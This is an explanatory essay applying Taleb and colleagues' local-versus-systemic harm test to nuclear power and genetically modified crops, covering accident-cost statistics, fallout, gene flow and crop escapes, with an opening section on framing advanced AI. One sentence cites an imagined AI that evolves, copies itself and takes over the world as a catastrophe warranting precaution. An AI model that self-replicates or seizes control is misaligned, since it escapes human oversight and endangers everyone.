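# Advanced AI under the local-versus-systemic harm test: the comparison with nuclear power and genetically modified crops

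## The test and its two original verdicts

The local-versus-systemic harm test is a rule for deciding how much proof of safety a technology needs before people adopt it, based on how much of a system the damage would reach if something went wrong. Local harm stays with the place, users or organisation where it starts, so the rest of the system can absorb it and learn from it. Systemic harm spreads through most of a connected system or strikes most of it at once. Five authors proposed the test in 2014 and classed the potential harm from nuclear power (in limited quantity) as local and that from genetically modified crops as systemic. The same question now applies to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose failures might stay where they begin, as the five expected of a reactor accident, or reach everywhere, as they feared of engineered crops.

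Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) set out the test in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Nassim Taleb is best known for *The Black Swan*, a book on rare events with extreme consequences. His co-authors were the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI). NECSI dates the paper to 17 October 2014 and lists a reply that the five wrote six weeks later to a review by Trevor Charles. A hostile response, Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015), describes the paper as not peer-reviewed.

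The argument reworks the older idea of a precautionary principle, under which decision makers should act against a serious danger before science has settled whether it is real. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for instance, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Critics have long complained that such a rule can block almost anything. Read later conceded part of the point in *Risky Business*, a popular essay written with Burnham. They observe that full certainty never exists, so the Rio wording makes the principle look relevant to every decision.

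The 2014 "non-naive" version applies to far fewer cases but is much stricter in them. An action suspected of risking systemic ruin must not go ahead until its safety is nearly certain, and whoever proposes it bears the burden of proof. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis covers all other risks. Precaution may still be one consideration among several there, as in the paper's example of the case against cigarettes before the medical evidence was complete.

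### Ruin and repeated exposure

Ruin is a loss from which a system cannot recover, such as the extinction of a species or a gambler's loss of his whole fortune. Probability theorists call such a point an absorbing barrier. Once the gambler's money reaches zero, he cannot keep playing, so he also loses whatever he might have won later. Taleb and colleagues are concerned with ruin at the collective level. Whether one person risks everything he owns is a matter of personal preference, but a government has to consider the survival of the whole society.

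Small risks of ruin add up. Suppose that an action carries a probability p of ruin each time someone takes it, and that the occasions are independent. The chance of surviving one occasion is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin at some point along the way is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The paper explains this in words, without the formula, and gives one in ten thousand as an example of an individually small risk. At that probability, a single exposure carries a 0.01% chance of ruin. After 1,000 exposures the chance is about 9.5%, after 10,000 about 63%, and after 30,000 about 95%. The paper therefore advises treating any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, because whoever accepts the risk once as a reasonable "one-off" has no good reason to refuse it the next time.

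The total risk's climb towards certainty depends on p holding steady. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next, the total could never exceed two in ten thousand. Taleb and colleagues accept this kind of learning where harm is local but reject it for ruin, because the decisive evidence arrives with the loss. Near misses complicate that reply, since people can learn from them without anything being destroyed.

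The paper measures harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever counts as infinite harm. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. This reasoning is open to serious objection, and taken alone it would forbid nearly everything, because hardly any action has a risk of exactly zero. To avoid this, the paper treats some classes of risk as zero for practical purposes. The earth has come through trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years, and the authors infer that ordinary variations of that kind are not ruin problems.

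### Fat tails and the four quadrants

Taleb and colleagues look at the distribution of losses to tell which risks belong there. A distribution has a fat tail when the largest single event can dominate the total. Body weight has thin tails. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so adding one person barely changes the total weight of a crowd. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined.

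The paper's appendix gives the exact condition for fat tails, using two independent losses from the same distribution. The tails are fat if, as a threshold x grows, the ratio of the chance that the two losses together exceed x to the chance that a single loss does approaches two. The ratio approaches two because, when the total exceeds a very high x, one loss almost always exceeds x by itself, and it could be either one. With any number of losses, a total above a very high x likewise almost always means that a single loss exceeded x.

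Fat tails make past experience a poor guide, because a long quiet record may not include the one event that matters. The paper's example is the financial crash of 2008. Data from the 1980s onwards showed such stability that economists spoke of a "great moderation", while banks grew more dependent on one another, so that a local shock could become a global one. Independent shocks tend to average out, as the central limit theorem describes, but this is not guaranteed when the parts of a system depend on each other. Such dependence does not prove that the tails are fat, though, and the paper says only that the combined variations "may become" much more severe.

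Taleb and colleagues put the contrast between ordinary risks and ruin problems into a table. Its main rows, grouped by what they describe, are these:

| What the row describes | Standard risk management | Precautionary approach |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the harm | Localized | Systemic ruin |
| Aftermath | Recoverable | Irreversible |
| Relation between causes | Independent | Interconnected |
| Distribution of losses | Thin tails | Fat tails |
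| Origin of the change | Evolved, or tinkering from the bottom up | Human-made, engineered from the top down |
| Basis of the decision | Evidence and cost-benefit analysis | Precaution, avoidance "at all costs" |

The remaining rows mostly concern method. Where ruin is possible, the paper examines fragility, meaning how harm grows with stress, instead of counting past events. A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. Systems that have survived tolerate many small shocks but break under a large one, so the scale of an action matters as much as its kind.

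The row on origins is weaker than the others. The paper cites meteor impacts, which are natural, as a likely cause of mass extinctions, and it praises the Internet and Wikipedia, which are human-made, as platforms that grew through small, tested changes. How a technology came about is evidence about its tail risks, but not a substitute for examining them.

A smaller table crosses the two properties that carry most of the argument:

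| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

With thin tails, no single event is large enough to destroy a system, even if everyone faces the hazard. In the paper's illustration, more uncertainty about such a hazard might raise the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, which is a ten-billion-fold increase but still a negligible risk. With fat tails and local exposure, a single event can be terrible, but its harm is confined to the place where it happens. In another of the paper's examples, even a real monster in Loch Ness would not call for the precautionary principle, because its harm would end at the lake. Only when a hazard has both fat tails and systemic exposure can a single event be large enough to be ruinous and also affect the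 whole system.

Crossing the road meets neither condition for precaution, though people who think precaution leads to paralysis often cite it. Road deaths across a population have thin tails, and one pedestrian's mistake does not cause others to repeat it; if anything, it makes them more careful.

### The verdict on nuclear power

The paper's description of nuclear power matches the fat-tailed, local quadrant, though the paper does not assign it to a numbered one. Meltdowns, radiation releases and nuclear waste can do great damage, but researchers have studied these dangers extensively, and Taleb and colleagues judge that local uses of nuclear energy endanger an area much smaller than the globe. A country can therefore weigh costs against benefits when it decides whether to build reactors, how many, and with what protection. Taleb and colleagues add that it must do so with great care and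 in a way that earns public trust.

This acquittal covers nuclear power only in small quantities. "In large quantities", they write, people should worry about an unseen risk and invoke the principle after all. They leave the dividing line to "direct analysis" meant to ensure that the threat stays local. They name no number of reactors, so a reader cannot tell from the paper alone whether the world's present fleet counts as small. Read and Burnham keep the reservation, listing "certainly GMOs and possibly nuclear power" among the things the principle could stop.

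Nuclear waste does not fit the verdict well. The paper acknowledges that some of it stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and its measure of harm includes duration. On this account, the harm is limited in area but barely limited in time. The paper does not examine the empirical question of whether the accident record supports even the limit on area.

The paper's conflict-of-interest statement discloses that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a United States industry body, paid Taleb to lecture on risk management and Black Swan risks in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. The payment doesn't refute the paper's reasoning, but it is relevant to a reader weighing the milder of the two verdicts.

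### The verdict on modified crops

The authors hold that genetically modified crops present systemic risks "even in small amounts", chiefly because living things reproduce. Modified plants can spread unintentionally and cross with wild plants. Once the genes have mixed, nobody can separate the two populations, so a mistake discovered later cannot be undone.

Monoculture, growing a single crop over large areas, makes this worse. If every field holds the same plant, one weakness can destroy the whole harvest, as the nineteenth-century potato famine showed. Taleb and colleagues count even the monoculture of traditional crops as a possible source of global harm. The long evolutionary history of those crops reassures them somewhat, but an engineered gene has no such history in its new setting.

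This leads to the paper's objection to top-down engineering. The paper distinguishes genetic modification from selective breeding, which farmers have practiced for thousands of years and which defenders of the technology often cite as a precedent. Breeding works through small changes that begin in one place, so a harmful variety tends to die out there before it spreads far. A laboratory can put a fish gene into a tomato, and seed companies can then make the new plant a large share of its species too quickly for a harmful variety to die out locally first. The paper concludes that the losses from such errors have fat tails.

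The paper also argues that an undetected health hazard in modified crops would reach nearly everybody. In 2014, almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans in the United States came from modified varieties, and corn is used in processed food as syrup, oil, starch and meal. According to the paper, producers do not test these foods in humans before selling them, and regulators judge an added protein by the limited existing knowledge of its dangers.

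The paper rejects two common defences of genetically modified crops. The first is that they relieve hunger, with "golden rice", which carries a precursor of vitamin A, as the leading example. The authors answer that vitamin fortification and better economic policy can do the same job, and they compare using a poorly understood technology for this purpose to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The second defence is that Europeans brought potatoes and tomatoes from the Americas without causing an environmental disaster. The authors reply that those plants had developed gradually, and that no number of harmless trials shows that the next one will be harmless too. By this reasoning, a safety record, however long in human terms, is almost no evidence that a modified crop is safe. Field evidence can still test the authors' premises, such as how far the genes travel and whether they persist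 in wild populations.

The verdict on genetically modified crops does not fully fit the test in two respects. The introduction reserves the principle for total, irreversible ruin and gives the extinction of humanity or of all life as examples. The discussion of crops refers to "considerable and irreversible" damage to health and the environment, which is grave but falls well short of extinction. It also does not trace the steps from a faulty corn variety to ruin on that scale. Read and Burnham come closer to naming a path, through the collapse of vast uniform monocultures and a linked collapse of biodiversity, but they do not work it out either.

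The other difficulty is consistency. Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccination because, they say, it poses no systemic risk, and they exempt antibiotics as long as their use stays local in scale. But a vaccine given across the world would expose people to any hidden fault in it, much as corn syrup does. The health argument against crops requires only that the same product be in everyone's food, not that anything spread between fields or people. By that reasoning, the paper should at least explain why widespread vaccination is exempt, but it discusses vaccination in only two sentences.

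### Connectivity and five working questions

Taleb and colleagues think the test can be applied without identifying the specific harm. In a complex system, they argue, no experiment can cover all the conditions that will arise, so some dangers will always remain unknown. But analysis can establish "robustly" whether a risk is systemic, by examining how well the system's connections would carry harm. Oceans, deserts and mountains are natural barriers. Even large forest fires are small compared with the planet, whereas dust from a meteor impact can spread around the globe through the atmosphere. Modern transport and finance have removed many such barriers to invasive species, infections and banking crises.

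They therefore favour restoring boundaries, so that failures become local again and people can experiment safely. Where this is impossible, they ask for thorough analysis of the global effects before anyone acts. They distrust protective measures that add new interventions, since the side effects may create the next systemic risk.

The claim about connectivity goes too far if it means that connections alone decide the case. Something harmful also has to travel along them and keep its strength. One objection to the paper is that, by the logic of the butterfly effect, scratching one's nose might end life on earth. The paper replies that small disturbances affect large systems only under specific conditions in which amplification occurs. Applying the test therefore requires some account of amplification as well as a map of the connections, even if it cannot name the exact harm. Grist's *dealing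 with the rational fear about gmos and global catastrophe*, a reply to the paper, gives this view some support. Its example of a catastrophe that warrants precaution is an artificial intelligence that evolves, copies itself and takes over the world. This may be very unlikely, but people can imagine how it might happen.

The paper uses the word "systemic" for several properties. A technology that the paper does not discuss may have some of these properties but not others, so it helps to separate them into five questions.

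1. Does the thing itself spread? Pollen and seed do, while a reactor stays where its builders put it. Spread of this kind is not yet harm, as the potato's journey across the Atlantic shows.
2. Does its harm spread? This is propagation, in which one harmful event causes further ones elsewhere. A failing bank can bring down other banks although no bank makes copies of itself.
3. Do failures coincide? Many systems can fail together because they share a cause, whether or not one failure triggers the next. Correlated failure is the danger in monoculture, and also in the paper's argument about food and health.
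4. Can it be undone? A technology is reversible if people can withdraw it at the source. Damage is recoverable if they can repair it afterwards. Doctors could stop prescribing thalidomide, a sedative that the paper lists among medicine's unforeseen errors, but stopping did not repair the birth defects.
5. Could the result be ruin?

The precautionary principle applies only if the answer to the last question is yes and the harm could reach the whole system by a route such as propagation or correlated failure. It does not apply to something that spreads but does no serious harm. The answer to the fourth question must also be no, at least within the time available, because a withdrawal that comes early enough keeps the system away from the barrier.

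### Where AI comes in

The 2014 paper does not mention AI. Read and Burnham mention it only in passing, as part of the future that supporters of a rival "proactionary" principle want to bring about sooner. Taleb has since discussed AI, but as an investor. Kniazhevich (2026), in *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility*, reports his warning that markets underprice the risk of a large fall and that some software companies will probably go bankrupt. Taleb was assessing share prices there, not whether AI's potential harm is local or systemic.

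Applying the five questions to AI requires a few technical terms. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules that programmers write by hand. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, that let it carry out tasks of many steps with little human supervision. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents, unlike earlier generative models, can act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the other systems to which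 they connect.

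## Is harm from nuclear power bounded?

Taleb and colleagues describe the potential harm from nuclear energy as "comparatively limited and better characterized" than that from modified crops. Harm can be bounded in area, if the damage stops at some distance from the reactor; in cost, if no accident can exceed some sum; or in duration, if the damage eventually ends. Their 2014 judgment relies on the limit on area, which the accident record mostly supports. Nobody has yet found a limit on cost. The damage fades, but some of it takes centuries to do so, and the waste stays dangerous for far longer.

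A reactor produces heat by splitting atoms in its fuel. Operators can stop that reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so it needs cooling long afterwards. If the cooling fails, the core can melt and radioactive material may escape. Three accidents dominate the record of commercial nuclear power. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and part of a core melted. In 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems, and three cores melted.

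### The statistics of cost

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) studied how often nuclear accidents happen and how the losses vary in size. Their 2015 preprint of the same title explains how they built their list of accidents. They searched published reports, company filings and newspapers for events that killed at least one person or did at least $50,000 of damage, whether at power plants or elsewhere in the fuel cycle, such as mines and enrichment works. For each event they added up the costs of lost property, emergency response, evacuation, clean-up, lost output, fines and insurance claims, plus $6 million for each death. The main statistics cover only events that cost more than $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported.

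Such events now happen about 0.003 times per reactor per year, or just over once a year across all the world's reactors. The rate fell from the 1970s onwards, dropped markedly after Chernobyl, and has stayed roughly level since. In the preprint, the median cost of an event above the threshold also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

The largest losses moved in the opposite direction. After Three Mile Island, the costs follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for fat tails. If u is the smallest loss that counts, the chance that an accident costs more than x is

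P(loss > x) = (u / x)^α

The exponent α measures how quickly large losses become rare, and a low α means a fat tail. Wheatley and his co-authors estimate an extremely low α of 0.5 to 0.6. In their data, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) lists Chernobyl at $259 billion, Fukushima at $166 billion, and the third-costliest event, at Tsuruga in Japan in 1995, at $15.5 billion.

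If α is below 1 and losses have no upper limit, the average loss is infinite. With α = 0.55, for example, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by a factor of only about 3.5 (10 to the power 0.55) each time the loss grows tenfold. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion are therefore rarer than losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, but so much larger that they add 2.8 times as much to the average. Losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion add 2.8 times as much again, and each further tenfold range adds 2.8 times as much as the one before it.

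In practice there must be some limit, since the world's wealth is finite. Calling the limit c, the average loss per accident is

α / (1 − α) × (c^(1−α) − u^(1−α)) / (u^(−α) − c^(−α))

With losses in millions of dollars, a floor of 20 and a cap at Fukushima's 166,089, this gives 1.222 × (223.4 − 3.85) / (0.1925 − 0.0013), or about 1,400. The average accident then costs $1.4 billion. Higher caps change the result considerably:

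| Largest loss assumed possible | Average loss per accident |
|---|---|
| $166 billion (Fukushima) | about $1.4 billion |
| $1.66 trillion | about $4 billion |
| $16.6 trillion | about $11 billion |

The median in this model stays near $70 million at every cap. The cap therefore barely affects the typical accident but largely determines the average, and the data provide little basis for choosing it. The preprint gives slightly higher averages for the first two caps, $1.5 billion and $5.5 billion, which appear to come from a variant with an even fatter tail. On the highest cap, Wheatley and colleagues note that New York and Zurich are both fairly close to working reactors, and that losing such a city could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

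This weakens the claim that scientists have characterised nuclear harm well. They know a great deal about how radiation affects the body and how reactors fail, but the expected cost of an accident depends mostly on a number no one has observed.

Conventional studies did not predict tails of this kind. According to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), the usual charts of man-made risks show thin tails for nuclear losses but thicker ones for other hazards. Conventional studies rely on probabilistic safety assessment, in which engineers list the sequences of faults that could lead to an accident and assign each a probability. The assessment therefore omits any sequence the engineers did not think of.

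### Dragon kings

Wheatley and his co-authors also argue that the worst accidents are larger than even a Pareto tail would predict. They call these accidents "dragon kings", Sornette's term for extreme events that follow a different distribution from smaller ones because a separate mechanism, such as a runaway series of failures, produces them.

The evidence for a separate group of extreme events is clearer for radiation than for costs. The preprint scores each release by the formula M = log₁₀(20R), where R is the radioactivity released in terabecquerels (trillions of atomic decays per second), so one extra point means ten times as much radioactivity. Most events follow a regular pattern in which larger releases are steadily rarer. Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union form a cluster between 7 and 8, well above where that pattern would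 place them. A model with a separate group for the extremes fits significantly better than one without (p = 0.04). For costs, the corresponding tests give p-values of around 0.1, which is only suggestive.

These samples are small. The radiation test uses 15 events, four of which are the suspected dragon kings. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, warn that such tests are highly sensitive to the distribution the analyst assumes for the ordinary events. The size of a release is also a poor guide to its harm. Three Mile Island scores 7.9 and Chernobyl 8.0, but the gas released at Three Mile Island was mostly xenon and krypton, which disperse without settling on the soil, and it did little damage outside the plant.

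If the dragon kings are real, they suggest that one failure inside a plant can trigger the next until nobody can control the outcome. That would make extreme accidents more likely, but it would not cause an accident at one country's reactors to spread to another's.

### Criticism and reassessment

The headline comparison depends heavily on how much Chernobyl cost. The 2015 preprint valued it at $32 billion, an eighth of the later figure. On the preprint's numbers, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost about two and a half times as much as all other events combined, instead of nearly five times. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) still used the lower value in March 2016. The cost distribution has a fat tail either way, since Fukushima alone cost more than all the other events in the preprint's list combined.

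The preprint's choice of events is also open to question. Its fourth-costliest accident was a 1957 fire at Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made parts for nuclear weapons. The Tsuruga event was a sodium coolant leak at Monju, an experimental reactor, and released no radioactive material.

Two of the three authors later rebuilt the dataset with new colleagues (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018). *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* describes the new collection as "of much higher quality" than the earlier one and calls it misleading to count accidents at weapons plants and experimental reactors as core damage at commercial ones. More than 90% of the entries have official sources, and a specialist in nuclear technology reviewed the events. The new list contains 870 events at civilian facilities, and the three major accidents still account for about 80% of the total cost. With better-selected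 cases, the distribution of costs therefore still has a fat tail, although the new totals leave out the clean-up of Sellafield, a large British reprocessing site.

The reassessment matters more for the frequency of accidents. Rose and Sweeting (2016) drew on the older data, including Sovacool's, and estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). With about 400 reactors in operation, that would mean a core melt somewhere roughly every nine years. Rose and Sweeting also found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents.

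In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues reach a milder conclusion by including near misses. They assign each near miss a probability of ending in core damage, add these up, and divide by the years of operation. Ten near misses with a one-in-a-hundred chance each would count as a tenth of an accident. By this measure, the risk at American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and a cautious estimate for current-generation Western reactors is one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

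The previous section's formula for repeated exposure leaves out this kind of learning. People learned by studying accidents and near misses that left most of the system intact. But Wheatley and his co-authors acknowledge that the method may miss rare events beyond anything the plants' designers planned for. The American safety models failed to include 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010. One of the co-authors works at a Swiss nuclear plant.

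The same paper multiplies its accident rate by an average cost of $100 billion and gets an accident cost of about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the social harm from fossil fuels. But that average assumes that future accidents will resemble past ones. If the true average were ten times higher, the result would be about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The calculation is useful for comparing energy sources, but it does not establish how bad the worst case could be.

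Later work supports both the fat tail and the more hopeful view of prevention. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* extends the collection to 1,250 events. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, again find a Pareto distribution, this time for the severity of near misses, with a separate dragon-king regime for the largest events. They attribute 95% of the risk to external factors and calculate that new designs could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one per 300 years of worldwide operation.

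### How far the damage reaches

If "local" means "within one country", the harm from Chernobyl was not local, because fallout crossed borders. Workers at a Swedish power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away detected the radiation before the Soviet government had announced the accident. The heaviest contamination fell on parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, but rain also deposited radioactive caesium on hillsides as far away as Britain, where some sheep farmers faced restrictions until 2012.

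Unlike a disease or a seed, fallout does not reproduce. A damaged reactor contains a fixed amount of radioactive material, which is divided among the countries the plume reaches and thins as the wind carries it farther. This limits severe contamination, even though instruments can detect traces of a release around the world.

The area harmed by a nuclear accident is limited, but it can be large. In March 2011, Japan's prime minister asked Shunsuke Kondo, who headed the country's Atomic Energy Commission, to describe how the Fukushima accident might get worse. In his worst case, another explosion would drive the workers from the site, and the other reactors and the pools of used fuel would fail one after another. The failures would propagate only within that site, but evacuation, partly voluntary, might then have extended to 250 kilometres, far enough to include Tokyo.

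A full circle with a radius of 250 kilometres covers about 0.13% of the earth's land surface, which is local on a planetary scale. Evacuating Japan's capital region would still have been a national catastrophe, and a smaller country could lose most of its inhabited land. Taleb and his co-authors compare the endangered area with the globe, and their verdict holds on that scale. A government that applies their test to the survival of its own society could reasonably reach a stricter verdict.

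### How long it lasts

The 2014 paper's argument from infinite harm applies only to damage that never ends. Radioactive contamination lasts a long time, but it decays. Caesium-137, the main long-term contaminant around Chernobyl and Fukushima, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about a thousandth remains after 300 years. If harm is proportional to the remaining radioactivity, the total harm over all future time equals about 43 years of harm at the initial level (30 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). That total is finite, so the argument doesn't apply to this kind of contamination.

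Waste is a harder case. The plutonium-239 in used fuel has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and the same calculation gives almost 35,000 years at the initial level. That is finite, but longer than any institution has lasted. Waste does no harm while its storage is sound, so the danger depends on whether people maintain the storage or bury the waste somewhere that needs no maintenance. Bad management can be very expensive even without a major accident. Wheatley and colleagues cite an estimate of $170 billion for cleaning up and decommissioning Sellafield, and attribute about two-thirds of it to civilian use. That is comparable to the cost of a major accident, though it built up over decades at one site.

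Much of the damage at Fukushima is recoverable, but recovery will take decades. In December 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation, decontamination, waste storage and decommissioning at 23.4 trillion yen, then worth about $160 billion. Under the official plan, decommissioning would end between 2041 and 2051. In July 2025, however, the plant's owner said that large-scale removal of the melted fuel would not begin before the 2037 financial year.

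### Links between reactors

A hazard can also become systemic if many separate installations fail together. The statistics above are of little use for judging this risk, because the preprint's model assumes that accidents happen independently, and Wheatley and colleagues count several failures with one cause as a single event.

Reactors do share weaknesses. Most belong to the same generation and come from a few manufacturers. According to the 2018 database, each of the three major accidents had a similar earlier event at another plant. A reactor near Leningrad, of the same type as Chernobyl's, suffered fuel damage and a large release in 1975. At Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1977, a relief valve stuck open, as another did at Three Mile Island two years later. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disrupted its power supply, twelve years before the tsunami reached Fukushima.

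In these cases, a common fault appeared at different times. This is less dangerous than simultaneous failure because operators of other plants can treat the first case as a warning. The warnings did not prevent the three accidents, but operators have acted on others. According to the 2018 paper, they spent tens of billions of dollars replacing defective types of component across many reactors.

A single outside event can strike several plants at once. The 2011 tsunami flooded both Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, about ten kilometres to the south. Daini's four reactors escaped core damage, partly because one external power line survived. Such events cause correlated failures, but a tsunami or an earthquake affects only one region.

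War could cause wider harm, because an army could attack several plants or cut them off from the electricity grid in one campaign. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. The plant has since repeatedly lost its grid connection and depended on diesel generators for cooling. The accident record comes almost entirely from peacetime, so it cannot be used to estimate the probability of a campaign that damages several plants. Even then, the damaged plants would contaminate several regions but would not set off accidents at undamaged plants elsewhere.

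The effect that has travelled furthest is the human response. The 2018 paper splits the cost of each major accident into several parts (all in billions of 2017 dollars):

| Accident | At the plant | Health and public economy | Replacement power | Safety upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 5–10 | 0.1 | 5–15 | 100–200 |
| Chernobyl | 25–35 | 176–283 | 10–30 | 2–8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 20–30 | 64–115 | 100–150 | 60–120 |

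About 90% of the cost of Three Mile Island came from safety upgrades, mostly at other plants. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and imported natural gas to replace the lost electricity, which by one estimate cost more than the accident's effects on health and the public economy. A serious near miss can also lead to costs beyond the plant where it happens. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to a seal at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. No core melted, but the fire led to upgrades across the American industry that cost an estimated $30–50 billion.

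A country that depends heavily on one reactor design risks a fleet-wide shutdown, which is a correlated failure of its electricity supply. In 2022, about half of France's 56 reactors were idle at times, partly because inspectors had found cracks in the pipes of several units and the operator stopped others to check them. Such shutdowns can do severe harm, because replacing the lost power with fossil fuel pollutes the air and shortages raise prices well beyond one country.

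However, such a shutdown differs from the systemic harm in the 2014 test because people choose it, usually to prevent a worse accident, and can reverse it by restarting the reactors, as Japan has gradually done. Much of the money also brings some benefit. The upgrades after Three Mile Island coincided with the large fall in risk at American reactors, so according to the 2018 paper, one could arguably leave their cost out of the accident's total. This largely fits the test's description of local harm, in which the rest of the system survives a failure and pays to learn from it.

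The number of reactors remains a concern, as the reservation about "large quantities" implies. In an uncapped Pareto model with α = 0.55, doubling the number of accidents makes the typical largest loss about 3.5 times as big, so a much larger fleet with the same accident rate per reactor would produce much larger worst cases. But one reactor's failure would still have no way to spread around the world. That would require something like a hidden fault that made reactors on several continents fail within days of each other, before operators could respond to the first failure. Nothing in the record resembles this, though a highly standardised fleet would make it less far-fetched.

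Nuclear power therefore belongs in the third quadrant of the 2014 scheme, with fat tails but local exposure. Its losses have about as fat a tail as any that statisticians fit, yet severe contamination remains regional. Tail shape and spread need separate evidence, because the tail shows how much worse the next accident could be than the last, while spread depends on what connects the accident site to everywhere else.

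## Does harm from engineered crops spread?

Taleb and colleagues argue that engineered crops pose a systemic risk even in small amounts, largely because plants reproduce every season, while a reactor holds a fixed amount of fuel. Field evidence supports their argument about spread, since engineered genes have moved out of several crops and lasted for years, in one case after a single planting. But the known damage so far is modest and consists mainly of weeds that farmers find harder to kill.

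### How a gene leaves the field

An engineered gene, or transgene, reaches wild plants in several steps, together called gene flow. Pollen or seed first has to leave the field. Wind and insects carry pollen, while seeds drop before harvest or fall from trucks. The pollen then has to fertilise a compatible plant, of the same species or a close relative, before it dies. In creeping bentgrass, a turf grass, only about 1% of pollen is still viable two hours after release. A seed already carries the gene, so it skips the fertilisation step, and it may lie in the soil for years before sprouting. The new plant, sometimes a hybrid of the crop and a wild species, must then survive and leave fertile offspring.

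After that, the gene's fate depends on how it affects the plants that carry it. According to Ellstrand (2018), in *“Born to Run”? Not Necessarily*, a gene that reduces a plant's reproduction becomes rarer unless new pollen or seed keeps arriving, a neutral gene stays at about the frequency at which it arrived, and a beneficial gene becomes more common. "Beneficial" here refers only to the plant's own reproduction, so a gene that benefits a weed may be bad for everyone else.

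A small calculation shows why this matters for reversibility. Suppose that a fraction m of a wild population's gene copies arrives from the crop each generation, and that carriers leave a fraction s fewer offspring. While the gene is rare, arrivals and losses balance at a frequency of roughly

m / s

When m is 0.1% and carriers leave 10% fewer offspring (s = 10%), the gene settles at a frequency of about 1%. Withdrawing the crop then solves the problem, because the gene's frequency halves about every seven generations. But if carriers leave 10% more offspring, withdrawal comes too late, because the gene becomes ten times as common in about 24 generations even if nobody plants the crop again.

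Ellstrand reviewed 14 well-documented cases of transgenes in free-living plants, which grow without anyone tending them. The cases cover more than a thousand populations. Most of the crops that established themselves have small seeds that scatter easily, and most were known to grow wild before anyone engineered them. Soybean had not escaped after two decades of very widespread planting, and maize had appeared only as short-lived volunteers, plants that come up from leftover seed.

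Whether an engineered gene spreads depends as much on the environment as on the crop. In Hawaii, where a virus was killing papaya trees, researchers found a gene for virus resistance in 22% of the feral papayas they sampled. Virus-resistant squash has not established itself in the wild in the United States, where the viruses it resists do little harm to wild squash.

### Four cases of escape

Creeping bentgrass is the clearest example of an engineered crop that escaped and survived after the original planting was destroyed. In 2002, growers near Madras, Oregon, planted 162 hectares of a variety that the Scotts Company and Monsanto had engineered to survive glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. Regulators had not approved it for general use, and the state had set up a 4,500-hectare control area with rules on isolation distances. In 2003, strong winds blew cut seed heads off the fields. The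 growers destroyed the crop after that summer's harvest, and Scotts began to remove escaped plants.

*Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass* (Zapiola and Mallory-Smith, 2017) reports a four-year survey of grasses along canals and roads, up to 5 kilometres outside the control area. The researchers collected seed, grew the seedlings in a greenhouse, sprayed them twice with glyphosate and tested the survivors for the gene. Among seedlings from ordinary creeping bentgrass, 2.7% carried it in 2003, 0.25% in 2005 and none in 2006. The survey covered different areas each year, so the decline is only approximate. Pollen can travel much farther than the survey reached. In 2004, Watrud and colleagues reported that it had fertilised test plants they had placed up to 21 kilometres away.

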